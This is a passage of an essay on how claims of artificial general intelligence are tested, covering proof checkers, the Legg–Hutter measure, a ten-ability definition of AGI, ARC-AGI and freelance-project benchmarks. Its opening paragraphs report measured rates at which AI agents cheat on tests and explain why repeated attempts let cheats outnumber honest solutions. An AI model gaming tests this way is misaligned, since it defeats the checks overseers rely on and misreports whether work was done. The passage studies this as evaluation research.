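The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios and published the rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half. Developers build these systems by broadly similar methods, so such large differences suggest that training can reduce cheating considerably.

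Even a low rate of cheating can matter when an agent makes many attempts. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 0.1 percent of attempts and cheats successfully in 0.8 percent. Cheats will outnumber honest solutions by eight to one among the attempts that pass the test. These rates are not directly comparable to Gray Swan's, since cheating may be rarer or more common on tasks that a model can hardly ever solve. But the example shows why making thousands of attempts is risky with an ordinary test, even though it is safe with a proof checker.

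### Questions that no program can check

Most intellectual work has no cheap and reliable checker. No program can confirm that a history book is fair or that a company has chosen the right strategy. Some answers take a long time to check, such as a forecast, which has to wait for the event, or a drug, which has to go through trials on patients. If each trial cost $10 million, 5,000 attempts at a drug would cost $50 billion, so a success rate that is adequate in mathematics would be far too low for drug development. A model has to be much better at proposing answers when checking them is expensive.

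Developers can use a second language model as the checker, but it may share the first one's mistakes or accept a wrong answer because it is persuasive. Managers and editors also judge work for which no exact test exists, and they wrongly accept some of it. Without an exact test, a machine has to rely on its own judgement, as people always have.

A partial check can still be valuable. A lawyer's brief can't be proved correct, but a program can confirm that every case cited in it exists. A scientific paper may draw the wrong conclusion from calculations that a program has verified. The parts that a program can't check depend on how well the model evaluates evidence and how reliably it detects that it might be wrong.

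### Whether the combined system is a current method

A sceptic could accept all of this and say it confirms the original complaint. The certainty in these results came from an exact program, not from statistical learning. That program came from symbolic logic, the tradition Marcus has long urged developers to use.

A trained network does need help to become certain, but this doesn't show that AGI needs mathematics nobody has yet. Hilbert's definition of proof is about a century old, and proof checkers were in use long before today's language models. Developers already use automatic checks to reward models during training and to test their answers afterward, so networks combined with checkers count as a current method.

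Checkers did not supply all the reliability, either. Mathematicians verified the unit distance proof before anyone had formalized it, and checking the Jacobian counterexample needed only algebra. OpenAI published more than half of its 372 results without a complete Lean certificate. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, together under 5 percent of the total. Few people had read the papers by then, so more errors may have come to light since.

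## How claims of general intelligence are tested

Definitions of AGI differ in how much failure they tolerate, so a system can meet one and fall short of another. Standards in mathematics differ in the same way. A proof checker rejects a paper over a single invalid step, but a mathematics department would gladly employ someone who had to correct or withdraw fewer than one paper in 20. AGI Society lists more than a dozen proposed tests for AGI and notes that researchers have not generally accepted any of them. In one, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and treat success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence, even if the system fails the other two completely.

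### The Legg–Hutter measure

The broadest definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. The agent's score is

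Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. As in Solomonoff's method, each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Apart from a constant factor, the score is a weighted average in which complicated environments count for very little. Total failure in an environment that takes 100 bits to describe lowers the score by less than 10^−30, and an agent can fail in infinitely many complicated environments and still come close to the highest possible score. Under György and colleagues' exact standard, by contrast, one wrong answer counts as total failure.

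AIXI has the highest possible score, but even it sometimes chooses badly because it has to learn from experience. Legg and Hutter give the example of a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and hands it over if the player says yes. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by the 13th note. If the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note, a player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may do better, but only by luck.

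Under this measure, a program loses more points for being narrow than for making errors. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one, because chess is only one of the many environments that count towards the score.

In principle, the universal intelligence measure answers the worries about gaming and distribution shift, since it counts every environment, including ones unlike anything in training. But nobody can calculate the score, because K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by testing agents on randomly sampled programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disputes the weights given to environments, rejecting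 the principle behind them, Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations. Environments with longer descriptions get less weight, and a hospital presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent that was dangerously unreliable in hospitals could still score very well.

In 2025 Hector Zenil and colleagues proposed a practical test called SuperARC. A model is given a sequence and has to continue it or write a short program that generates it. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, a good program squares the whole numbers in turn. A program that prints those six numbers also reproduces the sequence, but it doesn't compress it and can't predict the seventh number. The researchers found that language models often wrote programs that only printed the sequence, and that newer versions did not always do better.

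Examiners can generate unlimited new sequences, so memorising old answers doesn't help. But the test covers only one ability. Zenil and colleagues' method, which searches through small programs, did better than the language models on short binary sequences, but it can't write a letter or plan a journey.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the psychological literature on testing it in people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues are an exception. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests rely on. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent means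 AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), points out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

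These still seem to be the latest scores in use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relies on them, although they are weak evidence about models released since.

Many of the tasks are simple, such as recalling the gist of a story after a delay. A system can therefore score 100 percent and still make errors in ordinary use, but it can't have gaps in the abilities tested. A score just below 100 is harder to interpret. Suppose a system scores 100 percent in nine abilities and zero in the tenth. Its average is 90 percent, so it passes a standard that requires an average of 80, but it fails one that requires at least 50 in every ability.

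Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mean lets strengths hide a complete absence of some ability, and proposes a compromise based on the formula

M(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

where the s are the scores for the n abilities. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as it falls without limit, M approaches the minimum. Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1.

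| Way of combining the scores | Nine perfect scores and one zero | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 58 |
| Fourati's average | about 38 | 24 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's mean as 58, one point above the total in the first table.) The compromise is partly arbitrary. A true zero would make M zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. At p = 0, this gives GPT-5 a score of 16, but a number a million times smaller would give about 4. The result is also very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to 30 percent, its mean would rise by only three points, but its score at p = 0 would rise from 16 to about 55.

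No rule of this kind fits people well. Someone deaf from birth would score close to zero for hearing, but nobody would deny that they have general intelligence. In 1953, surgery left an American patient, Henry Molaison, unable to form lasting memories of facts and events, though his IQ stayed above average. He could reason and converse, but could not have managed a project that required him to remember the previous day's decisions. Deafness and Molaison's amnesia would lower the score equally, but the amnesia rules out far more intellectual work.

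GPT-5's memory gap resembles Molaison's. Many newer agents compensate by writing notes to files, much as he might have kept a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities, not strategies that make up for missing ones, so it is debatable how much credit such notes deserve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

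Because this test is broad, developers cannot simply pick the one benchmark on which their model does best. Examiners can also write new questions, since the definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set. The test does not show whether an ability that appears in short tests will be reliable at work.

### Uneven abilities

One score describes a person's abilities fairly well because, as Fourati notes, people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. An employer can therefore infer a good deal from a few results.

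In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference fails for AI. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't change the total, which is 190. All the models the researchers tested did much worse on such problems than on the originals. Some failures come from misleading clues in the training data. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones.

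These experiments used older models, but newer ones are uneven too. According to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer tasks that most people capable of that mathematics could do easily.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect AI to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, a combination they call strange intelligence. People have blind spots too, and would do badly on echolocation tasks that dolphins find easy. On its own, then, neither an absurd mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. They also argue that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary, because another equally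 plausible choice of tasks and weights would rank the same systems differently.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats one miscounted string of ones and zeros as decisive, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the system. Suppose a lawyer and a model each make a serious mistake in one contract out of 100. If the lawyer's mistakes nearly all occur in long contracts under foreign law, a supervisor can check those and skip the rest. If the model's mistakes could be anywhere, the supervisor has to check all 100, so the model saves much less work even though its error rate is the same.

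### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the term AGI should be abandoned. They say that evolution specialised people for a narrow range of tasks, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary programs beat him easily.

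Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply seems right. The ability to carry out any computation given unlimited memory is also a low standard, since a 1980s home computer would meet it.

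They then reject existing definitions. They say Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that claim true generality. But Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require strength in every environment. It ranks agents by their weighted average performance and has no pass mark. It also gives simpler environments more weight, whereas the theorem assumes all possible problems are equally likely.

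Their proposed replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The advantage is that a system doesn't have to know everything in advance. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, and exceeding people at all of them is a higher standard than what most researchers mean by AGI.

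If anything, their main point implies that human-level AI is easier to achieve. If people are specialists with many weaknesses, then a machine that matches them can have many weaknesses too. Changing the name also doesn't settle whether current methods can produce a system that does most kinds of intellectual work.

### Games without instructions

Speed of learning is central to ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a system can make mistakes while it is learning, but it must be able to learn every skill that a human can.

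The tests use new puzzles to guard against memorised answers. In an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell describes how GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that GPT-6 Astra played, the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. People have solved all of the games.

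Scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen very fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched only in March 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in December when an adapter preserved its reasoning between moves. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions for comparing companies' models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent.

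The gap between the two conditions comes largely from differences in memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. On the public leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the settings arguably make the comparison fairer. But the standard conditions let a model carry forward any notes it chooses, so part of the gap may come from poor note-taking.

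Contest entries show how a system can adapt while its parameters stay fixed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built around an open language model that ran without internet access. In each game, an agent tries a few actions at a time and records in files the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. This entry scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games.

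This is good evidence against the claim that systems built on statistical learning fail whenever they meet something absent from their training data, but it covers only one kind of novelty. Every game is small and turn-based and has a definite solution, and developers can practise on published games in the same style. Marcus expects models to do best in areas where somebody can verify the answer, as is the case with these games. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones.

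### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural plans and video games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

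The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had played ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly with the adapter, so learning unfamiliar games quickly is evidently not enough to produce an animation that a client would accept.

A second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project, so human level is somewhere below 100 percent. How far below can't be determined from the published scores, so it is unclear how close 41.3 percent is to human level. Even so, the increase from 2.5 percent in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that current methods had reached their limit in 2025.

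The index addresses the complaint that AI does well only on artificial questions with short answers. It is also harder to game than most benchmarks because judges examine the finished work, though developers could still train on similar projects. Reliability remains a serious problem. Claude Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the projects, and the score doesn't show whether it could tell which ones it had failed. Like METR's time horizons, the index measures what an agent can finish alone, so it leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or cooperating with a team, which is a large part of most jobs.

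### What researchers expected

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers. Of these, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was only about scaling, so a respondent could expect larger models to fall short and still think that reinforcement learning, saved notes and proof checkers would make up the difference. The survey also predates nearly all the results in this section.

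An earlier survey shows how much such answers depend on the definition. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts. They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, so a survey from 2025 may be a poor guide to what researchers think now.
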